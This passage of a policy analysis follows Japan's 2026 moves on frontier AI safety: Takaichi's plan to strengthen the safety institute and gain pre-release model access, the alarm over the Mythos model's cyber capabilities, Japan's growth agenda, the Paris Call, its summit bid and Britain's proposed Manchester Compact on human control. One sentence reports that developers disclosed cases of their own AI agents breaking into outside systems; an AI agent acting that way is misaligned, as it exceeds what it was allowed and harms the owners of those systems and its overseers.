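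Takaichi first cited the benefits of high-performance AI for Japan and the new risk of its misuse in cyberattacks, then set out her investment plans. She wanted the government itself to be able to evaluate such AI, so it would review the AI law and related rules and strengthen the safety institute. She also wanted to bring in outside technical experts and build a government AI organisation comparable to those of other countries.

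To evaluate a model seriously, a government needs skilled staff, computing power and access to the model. Japan had started to pay for the first two when it raised the institute's budget. Access is harder to get. The institute can test a model that is already on sale, but by then anyone else can use it too. To test a model before release, the institute needs either the developer's consent, as in its cooperation with Anthropic, or a legal power to demand access. Japan's AI law has no penalties to back such a demand.

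Takaichi did not say whether the review would create such a power, and its outcome could be much more modest. Before the New Delhi summit, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, officials were already preparing a legal change that would let the office share responsibility for the institute and help fund it over the long term. That change would make the institute's future more secure but give it no new rights over developers.

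A second review covered regulations across the whole government, with the aim of making AI easier to use. Both reviews were meant to serve Takaichi's larger project of rebuilding the administration and the economy around AI. Judging by the minutes, she seems to have wanted better tests because she wanted much more AI.

### Why the subject came back

The timing points strongly to Mythos as the cause. Takaichi used the same mild sentence about information security in February and March. South Korea held its emergency meetings in April. *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* (Sakamoto, 2026), a Daiwa Institute of Research report, says Mythos had caused a commotion among large Japanese companies, particularly in finance, by 21 May. Four weeks later, Takaichi was warning about frontier AI, and finance came first among the industries she wanted to protect.

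Some of the policy predates the alarm over Mythos. In December 2025, Takaichi ordered the safety institute to be expanded and her party proposed testing models before release. The statement with France also came before the alarm. Mythos probably did not prompt these plans, but it gave ministers a reason to talk about them in front of foreign leaders, which they had largely failed to do in New Delhi.

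The French hosts may have helped too. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the April statement lists the safety and security of AI among the priorities France shared with Japan. But France's role cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan's representative had talked about procurement at the digital ministers' meeting France hosted in May. Takaichi also took her concern about frontier models to India, whose government had left those models out of the New Delhi declaration.

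If Mythos was the main cause, that helps explain why the subject came back in such a narrow form. A model that finds old bugs makes it easy to show a bank or a ministry the danger of cyberattacks, but it provides no evidence about biological weapons. South Korea and Japan could also respond with measures that governments already know how to take, such as patching systems and sharing warnings. Common thresholds would have required them to agree with other countries on which models are too dangerous to release.

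### Growth remained the larger theme

Japan was also supporting a quite different agenda. Its foreign ministry published a translation of a joint statement on a partnership for AI opportunities, whose signatories support regulation that promotes growth. They want to cooperate on energy, critical minerals and chips, encourage venture capital, and look for ways to export AI technology together. The translation gives no date and does not name the signatories, though Japan was presumably one of them.

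The signatories mention a safe and trustworthy AI ecosystem once, and the word "risk" does not appear. The text closely resembles the technology agreement Japan signed with the United States in October 2025, which also favoured joint exports and light regulation. The resemblance does not prove that Washington was behind the text. A country can support light regulation and still test dangerous models, as the US government does. But Japan would be less comfortable signing such a text if its review of the AI law produced strict duties for developers.

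In late November the Japanese government prepared to declare that Japan aims to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China. It planned to include this goal in revised versions of the country's three main national security documents. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), the documents will call for less reliance on other countries' AI and heavy investment in self-driving vehicles and AI for robots and machines. The government also wants technology that would make Japan indispensable to other countries.

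The outline treats AI mainly as a question of economic strength and dependence. This is a legitimate security concern, but a Japanese frontier model could be misused or escape control just as a foreign one could.

### Loss of control

On 9 November, Takaichi joined a meeting on AI security by video at the invitation of the French government. She said that cutting-edge AI was creating new security challenges, including its use in cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the international community had to deal with them together. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) paraphrases her, so she may have put it more cautiously. Her mention of loss of control was still the clearest case of a Japanese leader raising one of the two severe risks that ministers had named in Seoul in 2024.

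Her reasons are less clear than in June. Between the two meetings, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their own agents broke into outside systems, and these would have made the idea of losing control more concrete. But Jiji's report does not connect her remark to them. The meeting was also explicitly about AI security, which made it an easier place to raise the subject than the New Delhi summit.

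About 50 people, including heads of government, researchers and AI company leaders, attended the meeting in Paris and online. Macron said they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

A declaration from the meeting, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It names the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as foundations for this work. Governments had left both out of the New Delhi declaration nine months earlier. The Paris Call is an even larger change for France, whose own summit produced a text that barely mentioned frontier risk.

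Takaichi's participation and the reports of her speech are not enough to establish whether Japan endorsed the Paris Call. The text would have been easy for Japan to support, because it credits Japan's own project and builds on existing frameworks. South Korea had a similar reason to welcome it, since the companies had made their commitments at South Korea's summit.

### The bid to host a summit

In late 2026, Japan still had no confirmed year for its summit. Switzerland will host the next one, in Geneva in 2027. If the United Arab Emirates hosts in 2028, as planned, Japan will probably have to wait until at least 2029. Before the New Delhi summit, the Cabinet Office was aiming for 2028 or later and had heard that other countries were considering bids. It had not yet settled the cost, agenda, city or date.

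Japan has won support for the idea but has made less progress on the details. Macron endorsed it in April and Modi in July. Takaichi raised it in Evian, and Onishi discussed it with foreign representatives in Geneva. On 10 July Takaichi told Onoda Kimi, the minister for AI strategy, to arrange an early summit with the countries concerned. In November she still described it as something Japan hoped to do.

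The foreign ministry's English account of the Geneva speech makes the bid sound more advanced than it was. In it, Onishi "announced that Japan would host" a summit at the earliest opportunity, but in the Japanese text he says only that Japan would like to host one soon.

It is also unclear how much a Japanese summit would do for frontier safety. At the July meeting, Takaichi presented it as a way to work with other countries to spread the use of trustworthy AI. In November, at a meeting about security threats, she linked it to international cooperation. She may have been adapting the same proposal to different audiences, as governments seeking support normally do. Until Japan publishes an agenda, the bid is stronger evidence that it wants a leading role in AI diplomacy than that it wants to revive the work on thresholds.

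### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made human control of AI central to his country's 2027 G20 presidency, giving Japan and South Korea a new proposal to respond to. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for people to be able to intervene in advanced AI systems, for incident reporting, and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

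Neither Japan nor South Korea appears to have replied publicly by 5 December. Five days is a short time for a government to take a position on an international agreement that does not exist yet, so the lack of a reply is not evidence of reluctance. Both are G20 members and will have to respond during 2027.

The proposal fits much of what the two governments already do or say. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large models to monitor and respond to safety incidents, so the government could support incident reporting with little change in policy. Japan is expanding an institute that could carry out independent checks, and Takaichi has now said that countries must tackle loss of control together. Japan and Britain also agreed a Frontier Technology Partnership in June, which gives their officials another reason to work together.

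The United States is again likely to be the obstacle. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Burnham argued for global AI rules through the G20 in September, President Trump rejected the idea. In New Delhi, Japan and South Korea could sign the same text as their main ally because it required so little of anyone. An agreement on independent checks and human control would require more, and the two governments might have to decide whether to support it without Washington, as they did with the much weaker Paris statement in 2025.
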